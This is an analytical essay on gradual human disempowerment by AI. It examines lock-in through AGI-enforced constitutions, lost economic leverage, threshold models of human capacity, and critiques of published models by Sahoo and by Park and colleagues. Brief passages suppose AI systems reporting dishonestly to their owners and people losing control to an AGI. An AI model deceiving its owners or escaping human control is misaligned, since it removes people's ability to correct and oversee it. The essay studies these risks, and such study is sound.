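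In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Most organisations were working again within days, having repaired the same systems rather than learned to work without them. The incident therefore shows how far one failure can spread, but provides little evidence of how a society would manage if it had to give up a system for good.

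A society that can't safely switch off all its AI at once could still withdraw from it gradually, starting with the services that people can most easily run themselves. Countries are replacing fossil fuels over several decades, even though stopping all use tomorrow would be catastrophic. A society could also replace one AI system with another that it trusts more, since depending on AI in general does not mean depending on a particular supplier.

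This objection is strong, but a gradual withdrawal requires lasting political support. Suppose a country can return 5% of its automated services to human operation each year, so the programme takes 20 years. If elections are held every four years, the programme must survive four of them before it is finished. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving all four is about 41%. Competitors that kept their AI would have lower costs, which would give each new government a reason to stop.

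### Lost leverage

People lose their leverage over rulers and employers who no longer need what people can withhold, such as work, taxes or military service. Kulveit and colleagues note that even regimes that took away people's rights relied on people, and tended to collapse if they failed to meet the population's basic needs. With AI workers available, an industry that harms the public would no longer have to persuade people to work for it.

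This obstacle differs from lost skill because a population could have plenty of skilled engineers and still have no way to make anyone employ them. It could also persist without anybody defending it, because the people in charge would have less reason to listen to the population.

The oil-funded states that Kulveit and colleagues cite as a precedent also provide the best objection to their argument. Norway had well-established democratic institutions before it discovered large oil fields in 1969, and it kept them. Its government had to serve citizens partly because it needed their taxes, but also because of elections, courts and the habits of officials. Similarly, retired people do little paid work, but most democracies pay them pensions, partly because they vote.

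Norway's example suggests that a society should secure good institutions before it loses its economic leverage, but it doesn't show that those institutions would survive indefinitely without that leverage. Norwegian officials and police officers are also citizens, with families who would suffer if the government stopped obeying the law. Automating their jobs would remove this protection as well.

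### Institutions that AI enforces

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of society as locked in at a certain time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows. Lock-in in this sense can be permanent without being irreversible. In some of the main cases, people in power could change society but never do, and defining lock-in as a state that nobody can escape would leave these cases out.

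MacAskill summarises how a world government, or a dominant country or company, could use AGI (artificial general intelligence, which could do almost any intellectual work that people can) to preserve a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and makes enforcing it the AGI's goal.
2. It gives the AGI the power to do so, for example by designing every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
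3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack can destroy it.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that the working versions still have the same goals.

The last step would be like asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it. Rulers have always lost control of their legacy because they died, their successors had other ideas, and officials disobeyed. An AGI could remove all three causes. A country could set up such a system alone, and it could last if no other country was able to interfere. Two countries could also bind themselves to a treaty that AI enforced in both.

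All this can be achieved in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold power for ten years. It uses that time to make another 20 years likely, then uses the 20 years to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 95% chance of surviving each period. Its chance of surviving ten periods is about 60%. Because each period is twice as long as the one before, the ten add up to 10,230 years, compared with 100 years if each lasted ten.

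MacAskill concludes that the point of no return might come well before the technology for lasting control exists, because whoever held power briefly could use that time to develop it. He thinks it is probably already possible to reach this "lock-in escape velocity".

One objection is that society has always been changing, and almost no ruler's plans have lasted. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The analogy shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it doesn't show that society is about to settle. The doubling, in which rulers use each decade in power to secure the next two, is also an assumption. Past dynasties had every reason to attempt this, and they fell anyway.

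The scheme also requires AI developers to learn how to give an AI system a complicated goal and verify that the system keeps it, which they can't yet do. If they fail, rulers can't rely on AGI to preserve their constitution, although people might then lose control to the AGI itself. Even if they succeed, the constitution could protect human control by guaranteeing that people may amend it. MacAskill speculates that the liberal values of the American founders could last an extremely long time this way. AI enforcement is therefore an obstacle to regaining control only if the enforced rules deny people control, or if a later generation wants to change something the rules don't allow it to change.

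In a gradual decline, there may be no such plan. Ordinary technologies become hard to replace because people have paid for them and adapted to them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives the example of railway gauges, the distance between the rails. An 1846 law settled a dispute between competing gauges in Britain. Early decisions about how companies train AI systems, and whose rules the systems follow, could similarly shape their successors. But the United States had more than 20 incompatible gauges before its Civil War and later adopted a common one, so this form of lock-in makes change difficult but not impossible.

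### Changed preferences

MacAskill thinks a dictatorship after AGI would more likely be supported by its population than secretly hated, as most fictional dictatorships are, because it could design its citizens to support it. He expects that most new beings will be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and that parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A regime that knew its citizens would never rebel would not need to suppress them or watch them.

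This could happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances when older generations die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, parents could end it by giving their children exactly their own values. Adults might also learn to change their own preferences. MacAskill gives the example of someone who makes themselves want to obey a religious teacher and want to keep that preference. Such a person would have no motive to undo the change.

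There are no data to test these arguments about future technology. The nearest present-day evidence concerns attachment to AI. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which young children quickly formed strong bonds with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for security while separated from their mothers. The study doesn't show that such attachments last into adulthood or make people less willing to restrict AI.

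Jedlička also gives a reason to expect people to resist. According to psychological reactance theory, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom become more determined to get it back. Citizens who found AI systems bossy or intrusive might turn against them, and children brought up by AI might rebel against it as others rebel against their parents. This is a good objection to the idea that persuasion or attachment would make everyone permanently content, but a weak one if people were deliberately designed to be content, because their designers could leave out the tendency to rebel.

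### Jedlička's case for conflict and reversal

All five obstacles can form only if people let the decline go far enough. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this is unlikely. He argues that gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, include only feedback that reinforces the decline. In these scenarios, AI weakens workers, which weakens democracy, which lets AI spread further. He says they omit feedback that counteracts the decline, such as job losses that anger voters, who then elect a government that restricts AI. In his view, these scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers.

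Jedlička stresses that people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Beliefs about AI could likewise change how governments and companies use it long before the event they fear. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for cases where the expectation of a technological breakthrough transforms society before the breakthrough comes. A prediction that humanity will lose control to AI could prove false because enough people believed it and acted on it.

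He also expects people to organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens today are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it.

Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be uniform and global, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate. He expects some countries to restrict AI, others to come to depend on it, and some to change direction after a revolt or an election.

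This correction is valuable because a forecast that extends current trends without allowing for resistance will usually make a decline look smoother than it would be. But Jedlička overstates the case when he says that all the feedback in these scenarios is reinforcing. Kulveit and colleagues do consider corrective responses, such as taxing AI companies, though they argue that the companies could use their wealth to weaken such measures. The dispute is about how strong each kind of feedback would be, which neither side has measured.

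The historical examples also leave open whether lost control could be regained. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. The Hollywood strike succeeded while studios still needed writers, so it supports early resistance but is little evidence of what writers could achieve after losing that leverage. Differences between countries help only if the countries that keep people in charge can compete with those that don't, or at least protect themselves from them.

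People may also mobilise in favour of AI. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs or investments depend on it, opposed by "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their work or their autonomy. He accepts that suppressing a revolt could strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades, or fix a society's path permanently. He also warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves because they have done so in the past. His argument suggests that a smooth decline is less likely, but he says that people could still lose control for good.

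### Human owners and politicians

Another objection is that people could change what AI systems do without a revolt, because the systems will have human owners and governments will still have human politicians. Shareholders can replace an AI that wastes their money, and a politician can campaign against a system that leaves voters hungry while it builds more data centres. On this view, AI might greatly concentrate power, but some people would keep control over it. Anyone who predicts that all humans will lose control needs to explain how even the richest and most powerful people would lose it.

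Competition is a more serious obstacle to regaining control than owners' ignorance of what their companies are doing. Owners often know very little about this, but today's shareholders also receive profits without understanding how the company operates, and they can still sell their shares or vote out the board if it performs badly. If a chief executive stops a harmful practice that every rival continues, the company may lose its customers and the practice will carry on elsewhere. Ending it would take a law that covers the whole industry, and perhaps an agreement between countries. Politicians already leave many harmful arrangements in place because powerful groups benefit from them.

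The objection also assumes that AI systems report honestly on what they are doing and that the law will continue to allow only people to own property. If either assumption failed, owners and ministers might formally keep their property and offices but lose the ability to use them. If both held, the objection would be a good reason to doubt that humanity as a whole would lose control, though it would do little to reassure people who own nothing.

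The two objections bear differently on each obstacle:

| Obstacle | Could public backlash overcome it? | Could owners and politicians overcome it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | It could save training programmes, but protest cannot replace missing experts | They could pay for retraining if teachers or good records remained |
| Dependence | It could stop dependence from deepening, but a sudden shutdown would hurt the protesters too | They could withdraw gradually if competitors did the same |
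| Lost leverage | Only partly, because strikes and boycotts need leverage to work, though votes might still count | They would still have power themselves, but might not share it |
| AI-enforced institutions | Probably only before enforcement began | Only if they had kept a way to override the AI |
| Changed preferences | Yes, if enough people still resented their loss of freedom | Only if they still wanted to change course |

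Jedlička's objection is therefore most convincing early on, when people still have the skills and leverage to resist. But they may also feel the least need to resist then, especially if incomes are rising. Jedlička himself thinks the decline could largely follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out with little warning. If the police were still human and engineers still knew how to run the power grid, such a revolt might restore control. Twenty years later, an equally large and angry crowd might face automated police and have nobody who could run the grid if it won.

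## When a smooth decline contains a threshold

If a revolt could restore human control at one time but not twenty years later, people must have lost that chance at some point in between, even if no single day seemed important. Some gradual declines contain a natural threshold, while others have only the thresholds that people choose to set. Researchers who study lakes, forests and ocean currents have described this difference mathematically, and it depends largely on how well a system can rebuild itself when little of it is left.

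### Declines without a threshold

In an exponential decline, a quantity loses the same fraction every year. In the imaginary country that automated its tax and welfare offices, the number of experienced officials halved about every 6.6 years, whether from 20,000 to 10,000 or from 2,000 to 1,000. The figure of 8,000 mattered only because the government's plan needed that many of them.

A steady source of recovery doesn't create a threshold either. If the country trains 1,000 new officials a year, the total moves towards 10,000 from any starting point. Even if training stopped for 50 years, the total would eventually return to 10,000 once training resumed. This assumes the country can train people when it has almost no experienced officials left to teach them. If it can't, the decline may well contain a threshold.

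Mathematicians call 10,000 the stable state of this system, because the number of officials returns to it after a disturbance. The starting points that lead to a stable state form its basin of attraction, just as rain falling anywhere in a river's basin ends up in the same river. A system with only one basin eventually reaches the same state wherever it starts.

A bistable system has two stable states under the same conditions, and which one it settles into depends on which side of a boundary it starts. *Abrupt Climate Change in an Oscillating World* explains that the usual cause is a strong feedback that amplifies change. In a shallow lake, for example, clear water lets plants grow on the bottom, and the plants help keep the water clear. Murky water kills the plants, and without them the water stays murky. A lake with a moderate amount of fertiliser running into it can therefore be clear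 or murky, depending on its history.

Such a lake also shows hysteresis, meaning it recovers under different conditions from those in which it collapsed. If the water turned murky when runoff reached a certain level, reducing runoff to just below that level won't clear it, and runoff may have to fall much further. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* points out that governments may therefore cut back a harmful activity and find that the damage remains.

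People often use "tipping point" without meaning any of this. *The quiet crossing of ocean tipping points* criticizes environmental researchers for applying the term to any level above which damage increases, even where the system has no second state to shift into. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026), even the mathematical sense of the term covers several mechanisms. The term is similarly ambiguous when Kulveit and colleagues call for researchers to look for tipping points.

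### An invented model of human capacity

A small invented model shows how a threshold can be present in a decline that looks smooth. Let *C* stand for human capacity, the skill, organisation and authority with which people can contest and change what AI systems decide. The units are arbitrary. Suppose that *C* changes at the rate

d*C*/d*t* = *C*²/(1 + *C*²) − *dC*,

where the *d* in the last term is the rate at which delegating decisions to AI erodes capacity.

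The first term on the right is rebuilding. When capacity is low, rebuilding is roughly proportional to *C*², so halving capacity cuts it to about a quarter. Rebuilding might fall this fast because a society needs both experts to teach newcomers and officials with enough authority to hire them, and both become scarce together. When capacity is high, rebuilding levels off at 1. The second term is erosion, which is proportional to capacity. The table compares the two terms when *d* is 0.4.

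| Capacity *C* | Rebuilding | Erosion | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.20 | −0.30 |

Capacity has two stable states, 0 and 2. It falls towards 0 if it starts below 0.5 and settles at 2 if it starts above 0.5. If *d* rises above 0.5, erosion exceeds rebuilding at every level of capacity, and 0 is the only stable state left.

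Suppose a society starts at *C* = 2 and delegates much more to AI, which raises *d* to 0.6. Capacity falls, reaching 0.5 after about 10.7 time units. If people bring *d* back to 0.4 before then, capacity recovers to 2. If they do so later, capacity keeps falling to 0, even though the society was once stable at the same value of *d*.

A stronger response moves the boundary and so extends the deadline:

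| People reduce *d* to | Boundary | Latest time to act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.82 | 7.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 10.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 12.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 13.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 15.3 |
| 0 | None | No deadline |

If people can stop the erosion completely, recovery is always possible, because capacity rebuilds whenever any is left. But recovery may be extremely slow. With *d* at 0, capacity takes about 11 time units to climb from 0.1 to 2, and about 101 from 0.01. If people need to be back at 2 within 20 time units, they again have a deadline and must act by about 16.5.

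The decline doesn't visibly change at any of these deadlines. Capacity is falling at 0.1 per time unit when it passes 0.5 and when it passes 1/3, exactly the same rate as when it passed 1, long before either deadline. As capacity falls from 1 to 1/3, the rate stays between 0.09 and 0.102, so a graph of the decline would look almost like a straight line.

Even after responding, people might not be able to tell at first whether they had acted in time. If they bring *d* back to 0.4 at time 10, capacity is 0.57 and starts to rise at 0.017 per time unit. If they wait until 11.5, capacity is 0.42 and keeps falling, but only at 0.018 per time unit. In both cases, they would see a steep decline give way to almost no change. Capacity would return to 1.8 after about 17 more time units in the first case, but would never return to it in the second.

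Ecologists have seen this kind of slow change in ecosystems that have passed a tipping point. In *Living dangerously on borrowed time during slow, unrecognized regime shifts*, Hughes, Linares and colleagues observe that people can easily miss or deny such a gradual shift, but that its slowness also gives them "borrowed time" to reverse it. *No warning for slow transitions* adds that such a system may appear to be in equilibrium while it is moving towards a different state.

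The threshold in the invented model comes from the assumption that rebuilding falls faster than capacity does. If rebuilding were constant, as with the 1,000 trainees a year, the same erosion would produce no threshold. So anyone who claims that gradual disempowerment has a natural threshold is making a claim about recovery at low capacity, where there is the least evidence.

### Where some policy still works

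In viability theory, a branch of mathematics developed by Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators, an analyst first decides which conditions are acceptable and which policies are available. The viability kernel is the set of states from which at least one of those policies can keep the system acceptable forever. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) calculates the kernel for a lake next to a farm. If the lake starts outside the kernel, even the most severe control cannot stop it from eventually becoming unacceptable.

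A system can be outside the kernel while its condition is still acceptable. Suppose people in the invented society accept any capacity of at least 0.2 and cannot reduce *d* below 0.3. The kernel then consists of every capacity from 1/3 upwards. At a capacity of 0.25, the society still meets its own standard, but no available policy can prevent it from falling below 0.2 later.

A system can also be outside the kernel and still have a way back. If the same people wanted a capacity of at least 1, a level of 0.6 would already be unacceptable, but they could return to 1 by cutting *d* to 0.3. For this reason, *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) separates the viability kernel from the capture basin, the set of states from which a system can reach a chosen target. The closest of these ideas to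 a point of no return is the paper's "trench", a state from which no policy can ever bring the system back to a desirable condition.

Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) introduced the framework in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* and illustrated it with ducklings on a river. The ducklings can swim against a gentle current but not up a waterfall. In the nest they are safe without effort. In the calm water below a waterfall they may also be safe, but only while they keep swimming.

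Sometimes the ducklings can reach the nest only through dangerous water. They must then either keep swimming forever to stay where they are, or accept a period of danger to reach lasting safety. A government could face a similar choice between auditing its AI systems every day to keep control and withdrawing them, which would end the need for audits but make public services worse for several years. Kittel and colleagues distinguish choices that can wait indefinitely from those that have a deadline. The government would have a deadline if its auditors were retiring and nobody was replacing them.

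### Sahoo's estimate of 18 years

At least two models published in 2026 try to quantify the loss of human capacity to AI. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that AI systems designed to attract attention will push governments from one visible crisis to the next. Institutions will then neglect prevention, come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, and delegate more decisions to AI. With less practice, people become less able to challenge those decisions, which encourages further delegation.

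The model represents this as a yearly change in capacity:

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ × (1 − *δD*ₜ − *α*·*u*ₜ).

*D*ₜ is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, and *u*ₜ is 1 in years when human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. Full delegation therefore removes 8% of the remaining capacity each year, disuse removes 9%, and the two together remove 17%.

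Sahoo reports that capacity reaches an "irreversibility threshold" after 18 ± 3 years. Formal procedures for contesting AI decisions, together with rules that direct attention to important problems, extend this to 25 ± 4 years. Protected budgets for institutions that work on prevention extend it to 38 ± 5 years. When Sahoo varies the two loss rates, capacity reaches the threshold after 8 to 50 years.

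These dates depend on where the threshold is, and Sahoo gives it a symbol but no value. After 18 years, about 3.5% of the original capacity remains if the loss is 17% a year, and about 22% remains if it is 8% a year. If the threshold were half the original capacity, society would reach it in less than four years at the faster rate and in a little over eight at the slower one.

The equation doesn't produce a threshold either. It has no term for recovery, and the number in brackets can never be greater than 1, so capacity can never rise. If people ended all delegation after losing the first 1%, they still wouldn't get that 1% back. Every loss in the model is irreversible from the start, and the equation works the same way after capacity passes the supposed threshold.

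This also explains why Sahoo finds a threshold with every choice of rates. If capacity loses at least some fixed percentage each year, it will eventually fall below any positive level. Sahoo says the system is bistable, but the equation contains no process that would return capacity to a high stable state. If delegation and disuse both stopped, capacity would stay where it was.

Sahoo's most ambitious package of reforms does lead to a recovery in the reported simulations. The published equation cannot produce a recovery, so the simulations presumably include something it leaves out. The missing part would be worth publishing, because the form of the recovery term determines whether a threshold exists. If training restored 20% of the missing capacity each year, with the same 17% annual loss, capacity would settle at about 54% of its full level, and it would recover completely if the loss stopped.

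The evidence for the loss rates is also weak. Sahoo cites experiments in which people's ability to correct AI decisions fell by 10–15% a month, then treats this as roughly 10–15% a year. If the monthly loss continued, it would compound to 72–86% a year. Short experiments probably can't be extended in this way, which is a reason not to base any annual rate on them.

Sahoo tests the model on US federal spending and reports that spending on prevention, adjusted for inflation, fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The paper describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. That cannot be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007. The percentages probably refer only to the prevention and emergency programmes in the study. Even if the decline is real, it doesn't show that Congress couldn't have restored the money.

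Sahoo's verbal account is more useful than the equation. It defines a "reversibility threshold" as a point beyond which normal institutional processes cannot reverse the erosion of human capacity. Past that point, humans would have to compete with highly efficient AI systems, and rebuilding their capacity would take such large and lasting investments that no institution would find them worthwhile. The threshold's position depends on how fast AI improves, how much institutions have delegated and which levels of government have lost the most capacity. Sahoo leaves its value to further research.

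This reasonably describes how recovery might become no longer worthwhile. But if institutions could rebuild and simply consider it irrational, the loss is permanent but not irreversible.

### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, do include recovery. They track human capability *H*, as a fraction of full competence, and the share *D* of tasks that people delegate to AI. If everyone behaves alike, their equations are

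d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*²(1 − *D*).

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they still do and forget the skills for the tasks they delegate. Learning is slow when human capability is low, but a constant *ε*, set at 0.01, lets people start learning again from zero. In the second equation, delegation grows when AI capability *K* exceeds human capability, and social pressure adds to the growth. A *K* of 1 means AI performs as well as human experts.

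For any *K* below 1, the model has two stable states: people keep full capability and delegate nothing, or they delegate everything and have no capability. When *K* reaches 1, the full-capability state stops being stable.

Park and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 people made these choices individually, with some randomness. When *K* was below 0.80, average human capability stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. The steepest drop came at about 0.85, which they call the critical threshold, *K**. They named the paradox after a result in ecology that a richer food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

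The figure of 0.85 reflects the setup of these simulations more than any property of AI. The equations have no special point there. Park and colleagues explain that random events push people across the boundary between the two basins before *K* reaches 1. How easily this happens depends on where people start, and the simulated population began with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of its tasks. With the standard settings, delegation grows whenever *K* + *D* is greater than *H*, so from that starting point it begins to grow at any *K* above 0.7, and this cutoff would be higher for a more capable population.

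Changing the parameters one at a time moved *K** between about 0.82 and 0.92, a fairly narrow range. All these tests used the same basic equations, so they do not show whether a threshold would still exist under a different assumption about how people relearn skills. The simulations also use a "scope" setting, the share of tasks that AI can do, which does not appear in the published equations. The standard value is 0.7, and a broader scope usually lowers *K**.

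Park and colleagues estimated how fast people forget from studies of students, pilots, drivers with satellite navigation and the Polish colonoscopy doctors. In each case they fitted one forgetting rate to one measured decline, and any model of steady forgetting could be fitted this way. They also compared their model with 102 mathematics scores from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three adjustable numbers, the model accounted for about 95% of the variation in those scores.

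This fit isn't evidence for the threshold. Park and colleagues fitted only the first equation, using each country's internet adoption as the measure of delegation. If *D* is fixed, that equation has a single stable level of capability and no boundary. The bistability comes from adding the second equation, which they did not test against the PISA data.

Internet adoption is also a poor measure of how much mathematics pupils delegate. It reached 97% in Sweden, and if it stayed there, the fitted equation implies that Swedish scores would fall close to zero over centuries. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the PISA comparison cannot establish causation and that the evidence does not yet support the predicted threshold, which they call a "model-derived hypothesis".

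Their claim that dependence is practically irreversible has a more serious problem. According to the supplement, people would need about 2,000 time units to go from no capability to half with AI completely removed, but the main text gives 77.8. The figure of 2,000 appears to be a mistake, because solving the published equation with the standard learning rate of 0.05 gives about 92 from zero, or about 78 if people start with 1% of full capability.

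With the corrected numbers, capability takes about 146 time units to fall from 0.8 to 0.01 under full delegation and the standard forgetting rate. After AI is removed, it takes about 105 to climb back to 0.8. Recovery is therefore somewhat faster than the loss. Park and colleagues, however, describe it as slower by orders of magnitude and say that a decade of delegation could require centuries of practice to undo.

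People in this model stay trapped because they keep delegating. When AI is much better than they are, each of them has a reason to use it, and nobody practises enough to catch up. A government that could restrict AI for long enough would free them, but one that could only encourage them to practise might not.

Required practice helps in the simulations, though less than the headline 92% gain suggests. At a *K* of 0.9, making people do 20% of tasks without AI raises final capability only from 0.16 to 0.31. To bring capability above half, people must do 40% of tasks without AI.

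Park and colleagues estimate *K* by comparing AI scores with those of human experts on tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law, though they warn that such tests may overstate what AI can do in practice. On this measure GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the threshold is real and the tests measure the right thing, AI passed it more than three years ago. But that wouldn't mean people lost the ability to recover in 2023, because passing the threshold only starts the decline.

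### Passing a threshold and coming back

In the invented model, people raise erosion, *d*, to 0.6 at time zero, past its critical level of 0.5. The point of no return comes 10.7 time units later. If *d* rises only to 0.51, they have about 53 time units to bring it back to 0.4, compared with about four if it rises to 0.8.

Climate scientists call this an overshoot. In *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) argued that warming can pass the threshold for a part of the climate system without tipping it, contrary to a common assumption. They used a simple model of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water northwards, and assumed that it would collapse if warming stayed above 4°C.

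They compared two futures in which warming exceeds this threshold and then returns to 1.5°C. In one, warming peaks 1°C above the threshold but takes about 3,500 years to settle, and the circulation collapses and does not recover. In the other, warming peaks 2°C above the threshold but settles after 1,150 years, and the circulation weakens and then recovers because the overshoot, though larger, is shorter.

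A rule from *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (2017) describes the trade-off. For an overshoot that rises and falls symmetrically, a system avoids tipping if

*χ* < 16*τ*²/*t*ₑ².

Here *t*ₑ is the time spent above the threshold, and *τ* is roughly how long the system takes to recover from a small disturbance. *χ* is the size of the overshoot divided by the distance from the threshold down to the level where conditions finally settle. Doubling the time above the threshold cuts the size of the largest safe overshoot to a quarter. If *τ* is 100 years and *χ* is 1, the overshoot must last less than 400 years. If *χ* is a quarter, the limit rises to 800 years.

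Slow systems therefore allow much more time. Ritchie and colleagues found that ice caps and the Atlantic circulation could survive overshoots lasting centuries, while the Amazon forest and the Indian monsoon might have only decades or even a few years. They conclude that a slow system's point of no return lies beyond the threshold. Its position depends on how quickly the system responds, how fast people can reduce warming, and the level at which warming settles.

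Later estimates support this. *Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2025) estimates that four to seven major parts of the climate system would probably tip if warming settled at 2°C, but only two to four if it peaked at 2°C and stayed above 1.5°C for only 100 years. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* puts the risk of tipping by 2300 at no more than 10% if warming returns below 1.5°C by 2100 after a high overshoot, compared with 23% to 71% under the policies of 2020.

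By analogy, a society might delegate too much to AI for several years and still recover if it then changed course quickly. The time it had to do so would depend on both its slowest and its fastest losses. Laws and archives, for example, may last for decades, but a team of engineers can disperse in months. Nobody has measured a value of *τ* for human control, so the formula cannot yet give a date.

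The systems may also affect one another. *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026) studies cases in which one system tips and pushes another past its threshold. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar connections between the economy, the state and culture. An overshoot that would be safe for the economy alone might be unsafe if it also led voters to lose influence over the government that was supposed to end it.

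A system can collapse because conditions change too fast, even if they never pass a critical level. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) analyzes a model of plants and the animals that eat them. The animals thrive if plant growth increases slowly, but if it increases by the same amount too quickly, the plants become overgrown before the animals can multiply enough to keep them down. Overgrown plants are poorer food and harder to graze, so the animals die out. A society might likewise adapt to a certain amount of AI over 30 years but not over five.

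O'Keeffe and Wieczorek also classify what happens when people try to reverse a change. Reversal at a "point of return" prevents a collapse that would otherwise occur, while reversal at a "point of no return" comes too late to prevent it. At "points of return tipping", the reversal itself causes a collapse that would not otherwise have happened. Suddenly withdrawing AI from hospitals and power grids could conceivably do this, though a model of grazing animals is no evidence that it would.

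All these calculations treat the ability to reverse course as fixed, but in gradual disempowerment it may shrink along with human capacity. Suppose the lowest erosion rate people can impose in the invented model is 0.6 − 0.3*C*. At the start, when *C* is 2, they could stop erosion entirely, and if they kept that power they would never face a deadline. But the power weakens as capacity falls, and after about 10 time units their best effort is no longer enough.

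## Drawing a line through a continuous process

The invented model of human capacity had a boundary because rebuilding fell faster than capacity. Suppose instead that human control shrinks a little every year. People clearly have it in 2025 and clearly lack it in 2125, but no year in between differs much from the one before. There may then be no fact about when they lost it.

Historians usually credit Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, with the first puzzle of this kind. If one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, then a million grains are not a heap. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), it can arise when cases line up along a dimension that decides whether a word applies, neighbouring cases differ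 only slightly, and the word applies at one end but not the other.

The same reasoning applies to control. A country that can overrule its AI systems does not lose that power by automating one more office, so it can always automate one more. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington gives everyday versions, such as the dieter for whom one more chocolate never matters. A minister considering the next automation project is in the dieter's position, since stopping that one project would protect almost nothing.

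### What "humanity lost control in 2041" would mean

Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. On this epistemic theory, there is an exact minimum number of grains that makes a heap. The way people use the word "heap" fixes that number, but nobody can know every detail of that use or how those details determine the boundary.

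If this theory is right, the sentence "humanity lost control in 2041" is either true or false, but a historian who picked the correct year would be right by luck. The theory's main attraction is that it preserves ordinary logic, but even its supporters admit it is counterintuitive. It is hard to see how our use of the word "control" could make 2041 the correct year rather than 2042. Governments also couldn't use such a boundary, because better data on engineers or elections would not reveal it.

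Most philosophers of vagueness think that the meaning of a vague word leaves some cases open. On one version of this view, supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making the word precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose that reasonable definitions of control date the loss to various years between 2034 and 2051, including 2041. Then "humanity had lost control by 2060" is true, and "humanity lost control in 2041" is neither true nor false. Oddly, "there was a year in which humanity lost control" is also true, because every definition gives a year, even though no sentence that dates the loss to a particular year is true.

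Other philosophers say that such sentences are true to a degree. Suppose control falls from 1 to 0 over a century, by 0.01 a year. In a standard version of this logic, each statement "if people are in control this year, they will be in control next year" is 99% true. Each one seems safe to accept, but a chain of 100 of them leads from complete truth to complete falsehood. Critics question the basis for assigning these numbers.

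In both versions, the limits of the borderline period are also hard to locate. If nothing in the meaning of "control" separates the last year of control from the first year without it, nothing seems to separate the last year of clear control from the first borderline year either.

People can also settle the matter by convention. Many countries treat people as adults from the age of 18, although people mature gradually. "Humanity lost control in 2041" would then mean that an agreed measure fell below an agreed value in that year, which anyone with the figures could check. This replaces the vague term "lost control" rather than explaining it, much as the philosopher W. V. Quine was willing to give up vague terms to keep logic simple. However, a different convention would give a different year, and neither would be wrong.

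The definition of a point of no return in terms of *R*(*t*), the chance that the best available plan would restore control, is partly a convention of this sort. Suppose *R*(*t*) starts at 95% and falls by three percentage points a year. It reaches 80% after five years and 50% after 15, and nothing special happens at either time. The facts determine the date, but only after somebody has chosen the probability. (In a bistable system, *R*(*t*) might fall so steeply near the boundary that the choice would hardly matter.)

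### Morison and Kass on whether death is an event

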